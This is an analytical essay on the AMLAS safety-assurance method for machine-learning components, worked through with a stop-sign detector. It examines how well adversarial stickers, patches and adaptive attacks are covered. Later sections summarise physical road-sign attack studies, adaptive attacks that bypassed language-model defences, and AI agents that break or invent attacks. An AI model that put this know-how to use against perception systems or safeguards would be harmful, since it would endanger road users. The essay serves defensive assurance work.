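| 6. Deployment | G6.1: the component still satisfies the allocated requirements once deployed | G6.2: differences in hardware or software don't compromise safety. G6.3: integration tests show that deployment is sufficient. G6.4: the operator manages any violated assumptions | Platform validation report; integration test plan and results |

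In stage 2, the developer splits G2.2 into a claim about performance requirements (G2.4) and a claim about robustness requirements (G2.5). Each requirement then gets its own copy of G5.1. The main line of support for the model therefore runs from the tests and proofs of stage 5, up through stage 2, to G1.1.

The arguments about data and learning (stages 3 and 4) support this line indirectly. Hawkins and colleagues use assurance claim points to connect them to G2.2, which cites the model and the data as context. Bad training data would thus reduce confidence in G2.2, but the test results that directly support G2.2 would look the same.

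### What the car needs from the detector

The argument for the detector starts from assumption A1.1, that the vehicle's safety process has identified the requirements allocated to the component. Hawkins and colleagues expect the evidence for A1.1 to appear in the safety case for the overall system. Work under G1.1 will not reveal whether that evidence is weak.

Paterson and colleagues give three allocated requirements:

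- **SR1:** the detector shall correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** in each frame, the probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists shall be less than 1%.
- **SR3:** the detector shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

They suggest setting numbers like these by starting from an acceptable rate of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps based on a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The engineers then need to know how many stop signs a car meets in that distance, how many frames the decision component needs before it responds to a sign, and how quickly the car can brake on a bad road. SR3 matters at complicated junctions, since a car on a motorway shouldn't stop for a sign that applies only to the slip road.

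SR1 is stricter than it looks. A car at a steady 30 mph covers 80 metres in about six seconds. If its camera records 30 frames per second, it takes about 180 pictures of the sign, and SR1 allows nine misses. Even if the first nine frames were all misses, the car would detect the sign only four metres later.

### From metres to a score

Developers don't usually score object detectors in metres or in missed signs, so in stage 2 they convert the allocated requirements into ML safety requirements. For performance, Paterson and colleagues replace all three with a single requirement, MLR1, which sets a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90 in detecting stop signs.

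Calculating this score begins with deciding which detections count as correct. For a predicted box $B_p$ and the true box $B_t$, the intersection over union is

$$\text{IOU}=\frac{\text{area}(B_p\cap B_t)}{\text{area}(B_p\cup B_t)}$$

IOU equals 1 if the boxes coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A detection counts as correct if its IOU reaches some cut-off, commonly 0.5, which is the IOU of two equal square boxes when one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width. MLR1 as written has no cut-off, so a developer would have to add one.

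Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. The detector gives each detection a confidence score, and accepting less confident detections usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises the trade-off as the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

$$\text{AP}=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

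The "mean" in mAP is an average over classes of object, which changes nothing here because MLR1 concerns only stop signs.

A detector can meet MLR1 and fail SR1. Suppose it reports 90% of the signs in the test images with no false alarms, but does not report the other 10% at any confidence level. Its average precision is 0.90, but it misses twice as many frames as SR1 allows. The developer has to deal with this under G2.3, the claim that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones.

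Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs a justification. They propose calculating distances from the development images and showing that an IOU that violates the mAP requirement also violates SR3. As worded, this check would show only that MLR1 is no stricter than necessary. The safety case depends on the converse, that any detector that violates SR3 also violates MLR1. This may just be a slip, but it shows that a single goal in the pattern can leave a lot of reasoning unstated.

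Pooling the test images can also hide a sign that the detector always misses. Suppose a detector finds 99 of 100 signs in every frame that shows them but never finds the hundredth. If it raises no false alarms and each sign appears in equally many frames, it scores 0.99, yet a car relying on it would run through the hundredth sign's junction every time. The detector violates SR1 if SR1 is applied to each sign separately, but it doesn't violate MLR1. An attacker who puts a sticker on a single sign would cause exactly this pattern of errors.

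The robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the detector shall satisfy MLR1 over a table of conditions. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high. Glare also has four settings (none, or an angle of 0, 30 or 60), and ambient light has three (normal, bright or dark). The sign may be unobscured, 10% obscured or 50% obscured, and its damage may be absent, minor or severe. This gives

$$4\times4\times4\times3\times3\times3=1{,}728$$

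combinations, of which 1,152 include an obscured sign. None of them records who or what caused the obscuration, or which part of the sign it hides.

Paterson and colleagues want domain experts to set the ranges to cover the situations likely to arise in operation. Setting ranges by likelihood is sensible for weather but not for stickers, because an attacker can choose an unlikely arrangement.

### The remaining evidence for the detector

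Stage 3 turns these into requirements on data. The images must be representative of what the car's camera will capture and must show signs found on UK roads. Each box must contain the whole stop sign, including any obscured part. The data must include an equal number of examples of every sign in the Highway Code and cover each viable combination of conditions in the table.

The example data doesn't quite meet these requirements. The pictures come from a different camera, so the developer argues that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. They were also taken in Germany, so someone has to find and remove the signs that don't apply in the UK. The developer merges rare wildlife warnings into one class, discards surplus speed-limit signs, and adds synthetic images because too few of the originals show heavy rain. The evidence that the boxes are accurate is that the labelling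 staff were trained and someone checked a random sample. All of these measures address accidental errors and gaps.

In stage 4, the developer chooses YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and starts from the weights of an autonomous truck's network, reasoning that the truck and the car see similar scenes, so training should be quicker. The developer trains many candidates and picks one that no other candidate beats on both misses and false detections. The model development log is the evidence for three separate goals: that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were all appropriate. The developer can explain in the log why the truck's weights were useful, but neither version of AMLAS requires an entry on whether anyone could have tampered with them.

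For stage 5, a developer can use tests, formal verification or both, and must justify the choice. The development team must not have seen the test images, because they could then tune the model to them. Paterson and colleagues add images at the extremes of the ranges, and images of combinations that have caused problems for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. In their illustrative curve, the score falls below 0.90 once fog exceeds 0.5 on the verification tool's scale. If fog never exceeds that level in normal operation, the developer can argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement for fog.

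The car's computer needs a lighter software library than the one used in training, and it stores the model's weights less precisely. In stage 6, the developer therefore repeats the verification on the car's hardware to show that the degraded model still satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3.

### Attackers in the 2021 guidance

None of this evidence comes from deliberate attempts to defeat the detector, but AMLAS (Hawkins et al., 2021) has several places where such evidence could be added.

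In Stage 2, a developer should include a security requirement among the ML safety requirements only if it influences how safety-critical the model's output is. For the detector, a requirement to keep the model's design confidential would probably not qualify by itself. A requirement to keep detecting signs with stickers on them clearly would, because a missed sign can cause a collision. The rule is reasonable, and it allows requirements that address the most worrying attack. However, it appears in a note, and notes in the guidance only clarify.

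The guidance requires that the ML safety requirements always cover performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that are "different but similar" to the training data. That wording doesn't exclude a sign with a sticker on it, but the definition goes on to mention environmental uncertainty, such as flooded roads, and variability in the system, such as a failed sensor. To find robustness requirements, they likewise suggest looking for variation within the domain, variation from external factors, and the inherent failure modes of the technology. A person choosing the input could fit under "external factors", but their examples of these are sensor limits and environmental effects.

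AMLAS also advises caution about the kind of robustness security researchers most often measure. It says that knowing a network's answer for one image stays the same under any change of less than 0.06 in the pixel values tells the user little about how the network will behave in rain. This is true and good advice for a safety engineer, but it also directs readers away from the part of the literature that covers attackers.

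In the argument pattern itself, strategy S2.2 divides the ML safety requirements by type, with goals for performance and robustness below it. Hawkins and colleagues put a hollow diamond under the strategy to show that a developer may add other types where they are relevant to safety, and they suggest interpretability. A developer who had applied the rule about security could also add resistance to attack.

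Stage 6 is the only stage with a required step that mentions attackers. The developer must consider erroneous inputs to the model, which may arise from noise, the complexity of the environment, or "adversarial behaviours", and document them in an erroneous behaviour log. Goal G6.6 in the 2021 pattern is the claim that the system's design is robust to the behaviour in the log. To support this claim, the developer must show that the system monitors for such behaviour and responds acceptably, and must explain in justification J6.2 why the log is thorough enough.

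This gives the team a place to argue about attacks, but only in stage 6, after it has written its requirements, collected its data and verified the model. AMLAS is iterative, so the team can return to earlier stages, though it would have to reopen most of the safety case.

The examples of tolerating errors also fit accidental errors much better than attacks. In one, a pedestrian detector is right in 80% of frames, and the car compensates by using the majority result from several consecutive frames. If the errors were independent and the car used five frames, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But a pattern on a pedestrian's jacket that fooled the detector could fool it in all five frames, and the majority would then be wrong too. In another example, the car ignores brief disappearances of a pedestrian it has already identified, which can't help if it never identified the pedestrian.

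### What the 2025 version keeps

Paterson and colleagues keep the principle behind the rule about security but no longer mention security when they state it. They say that an ML component has many kinds of requirement and that AMLAS considers only those affecting operational safety. The examples of other requirements at this point were security and interpretability in 2021, but in 2025 the example is the energy that a demanding algorithm uses. A requirement about stickers would still qualify, but readers now have to think of it without a mention of security to prompt them.

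The definition of robustness is nearly unchanged. The suggested sources of variation are now environmental features, sensor noise and differences between the people who work with the system. The text still allows further types of requirement, since it calls performance and robustness the minimum. However, it no longer explains that a developer can add another branch under S2.2 or suggests what that branch might contain.

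The largest change is in deployment, where a deployment assumptions log replaces the erroneous behaviour log and the clause about adversarial behaviours is gone. The new log covers the hardware, sensors, software libraries and inputs the model is likely to receive in operation. Under G6.4, the developer claims that an assurance process throughout the system's life will manage any violations of these assumptions.

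A developer could still bring an attacker into this argument by recording the assumption that nobody has put stickers on a sign to fool the detector. G6.4 would then require a way to manage violations of that assumption. Paterson and colleagues describe two kinds of monitoring that might help. Online monitoring checks the component's performance while the car is driving. If performance falls short, the wider system must be able to recover, for example by switching to another component. This is hard to apply to missed signs, because the car can't detect that it has missed one unless a map or another sensor shows the sign is there. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the operating environment that call the requirements themselves into question. A report of someone defacing signs to fool cars would be a good reason to reopen the hazard analysis, but the cars would already be in use.

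The word "adversarial" remains in one place, where Paterson and colleagues want the developer to gather verification data with an "adversarial mindset", within the intent of the system under development. This resembles the 2021 instruction to test models to breaking point by finding realistic ways for them to fail. In both versions the adversary is a demanding tester, and the suggested cases are bad weather, poor light and obscured signs.

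A tester could read the phrase more broadly. SR1 is meant to ensure that the car notices stop signs, which would include signs with stickers on them. Goal G5.9 is the claim that the test data is sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context. If that context includes vandals, G5.9 arguably isn't met until someone has tested for them. It is harder to say whether any finite set of test images could support the goal against an attacker who adapts.

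The 2025 text is a journal article, much shorter than the manual, and it describes its example as illustrative, so these differences don't establish that attackers were deliberately excluded. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, York's web page for the method, still offers the methodology as a download, so developers needn't rely on the article. Those who do will find fewer reminders to consider attackers than in the manual.

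### The defence of a narrow scope

There is a good case for dealing with attackers outside AMLAS. Whether anyone would want to interfere with stop signs, and what would happen if they did, depends on the vehicle and where it drives. The best protection may also lie outside the detector, for example in a map of junctions, which the team training the detector doesn't control. AMLAS is designed to take its requirements from people who consider the whole vehicle, and on this view they should pass down a requirement about attacks if the detector needs one.

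York's own guidance for complete autonomous systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), partly supports this. It describes how to find a system's hazards and derive requirements from them, and it points to AMLAS for components that use machine learning. It defines a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of the environment and the decision the system makes. It leaves out what the system believes, because a false belief is only a possible cause of such a scenario.

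For the car, this gives a scenario such as "the car is approaching a junction, there is a stop sign, and the car enters without stopping". The scenario is the same whether the detector missed the sign because of fog or because of a sticker. Some remedies are the same too. SACE recommends redundancy with diverse components, since identical ones will fail on the same inputs, and a second sensor of a different type could prevent the failure in either case.

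The cause of a failure also matters when engineers decide how often it may happen and what evidence would show that it is rare enough. The calculation behind SR1 starts from missed signs per 1,000 miles, which makes sense for misses that occur by chance, but an attacker can control the miss rate at a particular junction.

Engineers following SACE would also have to think of attackers on their own. In the stages on hazards, requirements and failures, Hawkins and colleagues tell analysts to consider each component's known limitations and the conditions under which it may fail. They offer prompts such as "less", for a detector that reports fewer objects than are present. An analyst who knew about attacks on road-sign classifiers could list stickers on signs here, but none of these stages has a step for considering someone who causes a failure on purpose.

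SACE assumes that an established safety process runs alongside it and recommends other guidance, so the analysis might consider attackers that way. The 2021 AMLAS guidance names five documents as examples of what to use with it. They cover aircraft development, reports of clinical trials, the safety of road vehicles' intended functions, and autonomous systems, and none is a security standard. An engineer can therefore go from York's component guidance to its system guidance, and then to a general safety process, without being told to write a threat model. Each document's scope is defensible, but the developer still has to make sure that somebody has written a threat model before relying on A1.1.

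A deeper difficulty is that the ML team has most of the knowledge about these attacks. A vehicle engineer can foresee that someone might steal a stop sign, which would defeat a human driver too, but may not foresee that a few small stickers could fool a car. If the ML team waits for the vehicle engineers to write a requirement, and the engineers don't know they need to, A1.1 will be false even though both teams followed the process.

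Hawkins and colleagues saw the general form of this problem in 2021, when they wrote that safety assessment isn't merely top-down and that the ML developer must analyse the model's outputs for new failure modes and report the results to the system-level engineers. Being easy to fool with stickers is, on any ordinary reading, a failure mode of the model. So the defence that security belongs to the system-level process works only if the component team reports what it knows, and AMLAS, at least in its 2021 form, already requires that kind of report.

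### Whether a careful user would fill the gap

The patterns would need little alteration to include an attacker. For the detector, a developer could add the following under S2.2:

- Context: a threat model in which a person can put stickers on a stop sign but can't touch the car or the training data.
- Goal: "The model satisfies its requirements on resistance to deliberate interference."
  - Requirement MLR3: "For every arrangement of stickers that covers at most 10% of a stop sign, the detector shall report that sign in at least 95% of frames within 80 metres."
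  - A copy of G5.1 for MLR3, marked undeveloped until there is evidence for it.

MLR3 is an invented example. It applies to each sign separately, so good results on other signs can't make up for a failure on one. It also covers "every arrangement", which makes it much harder to verify than MLR2. The developer would need someone with security experience to review it under G2.3, and the vehicle engineers would need to confirm that the threat model is realistic.

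A safety engineer who reads carefully but has never come across research on attacks would meet the word "security" in stage 2 of the 2021 guidance and have to consider whether security affected the detector's safety. In stage 6, the engineer would have to think about adversarial inputs because the step is mandatory. The guidance would help little with what to write, since none of its 52 examples features an attacker. The engineer would probably write a log entry that mentions vandalism, and perhaps ask a colleague who knows more. With the 2025 article alone, the same engineer could complete all six patterns conscientiously and never consider an attack.

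The intended readership makes the second outcome more likely. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy recommends AMLAS to safety engineers, machine learning developers and board-level decision makers. Security specialists, who would be quickest to notice the omission, aren't on the list.

The centre's prototype add-on for the drawing program Microsoft Visio may encourage people to stick to what is already in the diagram. It builds the safety case as the developer works through the stages and shows how much is left to do. The University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) says users can double-click certain elements to edit them, and in its example they can change only the text inside the curly brackets. This is convenient for filling in a pattern, but a measure of progress through the existing activities presumably won't prompt anyone to add a new type of requirement.

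The data pattern already has a better prompt in J3.1, a placeholder for explaining why its four types of requirement are enough. S2.2 has no justification of its own. The nearest is J2.1, one step higher, where Hawkins and colleagues ask the developer to justify the scope of the ML safety requirements and also explain how real-world concepts became measurable ones. A separate justification at S2.2 would require every team to explain why it needs only performance and robustness requirements.

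## The premise that test results hold when the attacker adapts

MLR3, the invented requirement about stickers, still has no evidence behind it. A developer who follows the AMLAS verification pattern would collect images of signs with stickers on them, run the detector and cite the results under a copy of G5.1. Suppose the detector passes every test. To get from there to "the detector is robust under attack", the argument needs four premises:

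1. The threat model covers what attackers can do.
2. The testers searched for failures as hard as an informed attacker would.
3. When a search like that finds no failure, this is good evidence that nobody can find one.
4. The result lasts after deployment.

The threat model can go into the context of the argument, and the deployment stage has a place for assumptions that may lapse. The two premises about searching have no place of their own, so both have to fit under G5.9, the goal about whether the test data is sufficient. That goal rests on a single document justifying the data. If the developer wrote that document with weather in mind, it would list levels of rain and fog but wouldn't describe a search, because no attacker chooses the weather.

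### Average error and worst-case error

Testing with randomly chosen stickers measures something different from what an attacker cares about. As before, let $h(x)$ be the detector's answer for frame $x$, $f(x)$ the correct answer, and $A$ the set of alterations in the threat model. If the testers draw alterations from some distribution $T$ over $A$, their results estimate the average error:

$$E_{\text{avg}}=P_{x\sim D,\ \delta\sim T}\,[\,h(x+\delta)\ne f(x)\,]$$

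The claim about attackers concerns the worst-case error, which is the share of frames that at least one permitted alteration can spoil:

$$E_{\text{worst}}=P_{x\sim D}\,[\,h(x+\delta)\ne f(x)\ \text{for some}\ \delta\in A\,]$$

The worst-case error is never smaller than the average, and it can be close to 100% when the average is tiny. Suppose each placement of a sticker has a 0.5% chance of making the detector fail, independently of the others. A tester who tries 20 placements has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. Someone who tries 500 placements on a copy of the model finds one with probability

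$$1-(1-0.005)^{500}\approx 0.92$$

However many random tests a system passes, they can't rule out a successful attack by someone who makes as many attempts as the tester. If a tester makes $n$ attempts without a failure, the highest failure rate $p$ compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$. For 500 attempts, $p$ is about 0.6%. At that failure rate, an attacker who also makes $n$ attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n=0.95$. More testing lowers $p$, but this probability stays the same if the attacker makes equally many attempts.

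Real placements aren't independent. Moving a sticker by a centimetre usually changes little, so failures tend to cluster. This doesn't help a tester who samples at random, but an attacker can use near misses to find a cluster.

Defences with similar average scores can differ widely in their lowest scores. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared defences against patches, which are patterns designed to hide a person from a pedestrian detector, using 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision was about 31 out of 100. The best three defences raised it to 76.5, 76.1 and 75.9, but their lowest scores were 55.8, 41.0 and 46.9 respectively. A safety case that cited only the averages would make the three look equivalent. Even the lowest scores cover only the patches in the dataset, so an attacker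 might do better with a new patch.

One defence, adversarial training, builds the worst case into the training itself. Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in A}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

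Here $y$ is the correct label. The developer can't calculate the inner maximum exactly and has to search for bad alterations, so the quality of the search matters too.

### Attacks on real signs

Experiments can partly show whether a threat model covers what attackers can do, and researchers have run them on road signs for years. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Altered speed-limit signs fooled it consistently in real driving conditions.

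Many physical tests since then have used conditions very different from those a car meets at a junction. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from various distances and angles. The attack succeeded less often at greater distances, but the prints were also much smaller than real signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a stop-sign attack on academic detectors that succeeded 85.4% of the time in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. A developer who tested only at night would have overestimated the detectors' robustness.

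*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a more realistic trial, in which a test vehicle approached an altered stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres. If the detector missed the sign throughout those 5 metres, it would violate SR1, because 5 metres is 6.25% of the 80-metre approach and SR1 allows misses in only 5% of frames. The car might still have stopped, having detected the sign from further away. A second model on the vehicle still detected the sign, but the researchers had designed the alteration only against the object detector, so the trial doesn't show whether a printed sign could fool both.

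The best evidence on commercial cars comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025). The researchers borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands and used three published attacks to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from them. They made two versions of each attack, each designed on a different publicly available detector. Not every car recognises both signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on a rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons.

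In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which measured how well each attack carried over to models it wasn't designed on. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, had no effect on any of the cars. In the remaining two combinations, the other two attacks, with published rates of only 18.9% and 46.1%, hid the stop sign from one car on every run.

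Three runs per combination is a small sample. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in 20. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't calculate statistical significance for individual combinations, and point out that earlier studies had tried each attack only once.

More importantly, Wang and colleagues did not adapt these attacks to the cars, because manufacturers keep their systems secret and there is no generally effective way to reverse-engineer them. Their results are good evidence that a vandal who copies an attack from a paper will usually fail, but much weaker evidence about someone who obtains the car's software or can experiment on the same model of car for a few months. For image classifiers, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes adaptive attacks without full access to the model as largely unexplored, so there is little research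 on the attacker that a carmaker might consider most realistic.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory partly explains the low success rate. After detecting a sign for one to three seconds, three of the four cars still had it in memory a minute after it disappeared, and cleared it only on passing the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could register it. Suppose there are five such moments and the attack works at each with probability 0.5, independently. The chance of hiding the sign is then $0.5^5\approx3\%$. A fake sign has to be registered only once, and with the same odds at each moment the chance of that is $1-0.5^5\approx97\%$. When Wang and colleagues modelled this effect, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

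Memory doesn't explain the stop-sign results, though. Only two of the cars recognised stop signs. Both successful attacks fooled the one with this kind of memory, while the one without it resisted every attack.

These studies suggest that MLR3 is too narrow for the stop-sign detector. It limits stickers to 10% of the sign, but Wang and colleagues list posters that cover or imitate a whole sign among the cheap and practical attacks. A fake stop sign beside a motorway would threaten SR2, the limit on false detections, and a car that stores detected signs in memory would be more vulnerable to it. The developer can reasonably leave posters out of MLR3 if another part of the safety case addresses them, but the threat model should record that decision.

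### How hard testers search

Developers of defences have a poor record of searching for failures as hard as an attacker would. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had argued that their defences withstood adaptive attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on an effect that hampered the usual search for failures without removing the failures. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. For five of the seven, accuracy under attack fell to 5% or less when the defence was used alone.

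Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits that each paper had set for the attacker, so the problem was that the original testers hadn't searched well enough, not that the threat models were wrong. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Tramèr and colleagues did the same for thirteen later defences in 2020 and found that all of them could fail. By 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues pointed in *AutoAdvExBench* to more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

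Adaptive attacks have also defeated many recent defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences for language models, most with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them. *Dashed Line Defense* reports that adaptive attacks get past state-of-the-art defences for image classifiers. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines a layered defence for language models that look up documents and finds that an attacker who has only read its specification can defeat it. Zheng and colleagues found that some of the patch defences they tested held up against adaptive attacks and others were easy to bypass.

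Athalye and colleagues examined every defence from a single conference that claimed to resist attackers with full access, apart from those with mathematical proofs, so seven out of nine is a fair estimate for that group. Some later studies may have picked weak targets, which would make their results less informative about a typical defence. A more serious limitation is that most of the defences in these studies protected classifiers against slight changes to many pixels, or protected language models, so their failure rate may not apply to stickers on road signs.

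A safety case's threat model should consider the resources of whoever designs an adversarial sticker separately from those of whoever puts it up. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, which few people who deface road signs have. But someone only has to design a successful sticker once. Zheng and colleagues' patches are universal, meaning that each one is designed to work across many images, and anyone with a printer could reproduce such a design.

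The number of attempts also matters. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), language models attacked other models over repeated rounds, adjusting to the replies. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% of the time over 15 rounds. A constant 1% chance per round would give 14% after 15 rounds, so we can't tell from these totals alone whether the increase came from better attacks or just more attempts. Either way, a report that gave only the first-round figure would be accurate but would badly mislead readers about an attacker who can keep trying.

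### What a search without failures is worth

Even if the testers searched as hard as anyone would today, a failed search shows only that the methods they tried didn't work. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Even careful testers can easily miss a combination of methods. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct private training data. An earlier evaluation of one defence had tried two changes to the standard attack separately and missed a weakness that appeared when an attacker made both. With ten possible changes, testing each alone takes ten runs, but testing every combination takes 1,023.

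A result labelled "worst case" may come from a small search. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses the label for the result of the better of two adaptive attacks. The paper states this openly, but a safety engineer who copied the figure into a report could easily mistake it for the maximum over all attacks.

Passing a checklist doesn't prove that a defence is sound either. Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs that a defence is only hampering the attack's search, such as random sampling finding failures that a supposedly stronger attack missed, but they cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this was a mistake.

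This gives some reason to doubt the better results from Zheng and colleagues. They attribute the resistance of one defence, PAD, to adaptive attacks to its complexity, which makes the attacker's search difficult, and that of another partly to its randomness. Much the same features made defences look robust in 2018 when they were not. PAD may be sound, but the fact that it has withstood attacks so far is weak evidence of that. It also takes about 30 seconds per image, roughly 900 times too long for a camera that records 30 frames per second.

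A clean result becomes more convincing when many independent people have tried to overturn it. Adversarial training is the best example. Athalye and colleagues tested a version of it in 2018 and couldn't invalidate its claims. Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes the method as robust in practice. However, the version tested in 2018 classified only 47% of small images correctly under attack. The method also scales poorly to larger models, and protection against one kind of alteration doesn't carry over to others. Even the defence with the best-supported result is therefore far from meeting a requirement like MLR3.

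A new defence for the stop-sign detector won't have had years of outside scrutiny. Its developer may have good grounds to claim that a capable team found no failure, but not yet that nobody can find one.

### How long the result lasts

A car may stay on the road for well over a decade, and attackers can use whatever methods appear in that time. AI is making these methods easier to develop. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code of published defences, and the best agent of early 2025 broke 21% of the real-world implementations unaided. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents had invented attack algorithms for language models that clearly outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposes such automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

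A search that matched the best attackers in the year of the test may be inadequate a few years later, even if the car hasn't changed. The developer can use the same tools as attackers to repeat the search more often and at lower cost. But a new failure may be hard to fix once the cars are in use, and a sticker design that works on one car may work on every car with the same software.

Changes to the car can also invalidate the result. If the team retrains the model or stores its weights less precisely, an arrangement of stickers that used to be harmless may cause errors. Repeating the old tests would only check the arrangements already tried, so the testers need to search for harmful ones again using the new version.

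### Proof in place of search

Formal verification is the best answer to most of these doubts. A proof that covers every alteration in $A$ doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched for attacks, and new attack algorithms can't overturn it. The developer still has to repeat the proof when the model changes.

A technique called randomised smoothing shows what such a proof offers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any image classifier. They add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, many times over, and see which answer the classifier gives most often. That answer becomes the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer under noise, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other answer. The smoothed classifier then provably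 gives the same answer for every alteration $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<R$, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The size $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The proof works by considering the worst classifier that fits the known probabilities. With two possible answers, an alteration of size $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ can reduce the probability of the original answer to no less than

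$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half, so the original answer remains the most probable, as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, with $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius is $0.25\times2.326\approx0.58$.

This guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the car would have to run that version instead of the original. It also requires the answer under noise to be correct. The developer has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Even if every sample gave the same answer, it would take almost 700 samples to establish $p_A\ge0.99$ with 99.9% confidence. Using 100,000 samples per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A prediction without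 a certificate took 0.15 seconds. Newer hardware would be faster, but a camera that records 30 frames per second leaves only 0.03 seconds per frame.

A radius of 0.58 is also tiny compared with a sticker. Suppose the sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels in the frame and changes the brightness of each by half the full range. Counting one brightness value per pixel, the size of the alteration is

$$\sqrt{400\times0.5^2}=10$$

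This is about 17 times the radius. To stay within 0.58, the sticker could change each pixel by only about 7 brightness levels out of 255, which would be hard to see.

The certificate doesn't cover the visible sticker. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any alteration larger than $R$, some classifier with the same probabilities under noise changes its answer. The detector may still handle the sticker correctly, but the developer needs other evidence for that. More noise wouldn't solve the problem. To certify a radius of 10 with $p_A=0.99$, $\sigma$ would have to be about 4.3, more than four times the range of pixel values, and little of the sign would remain visible. Much less noise already reduces accuracy. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with $\sigma=0.25$ and 44% with $\sigma=1$.

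In the AMLAS pattern, a developer would defend the step from this certificate to a claim about stickers in J5.2, a free-text justification that the proved properties represent the intent of the requirement. The developer could write there that the detector "is provably robust to alterations of the sign", and the diagram would look complete. The reviewer would have to notice that the requirement concerns visible changes, but the proof covers only imperceptible ones.

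Certificates designed for patches suit MLR3 better. They limit the location and size of the area the attacker can change, but not how much each pixel changes. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, the first method to prove that an object detector resists patches meant to hide objects. The proof holds for objects the method can certify and attackers within its threat model. In tests on ordinary images, DetectorGuard reduced performance by less than 1%.

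Zheng and colleagues compared DetectorGuard and a newer method, ObjectSeeker, with uncertified defences, which offer no proof. With one patch per image and a common detector, the certified methods scored 68.5 and 69.2 for average precision, while the best uncertified defence scored 87.4. These figures measure performance under one attack and leave out what the certified methods can guarantee against others, so a certified method might be worth more in a safety case despite its lower score. ObjectSeeker needs limits on the size and number of patches, and the computation it needs rises exponentially with the number. MLR3 allows any number of small stickers, so a developer using ObjectSeeker would have to amend it, perhaps to allow only one sticker, and justify the change.

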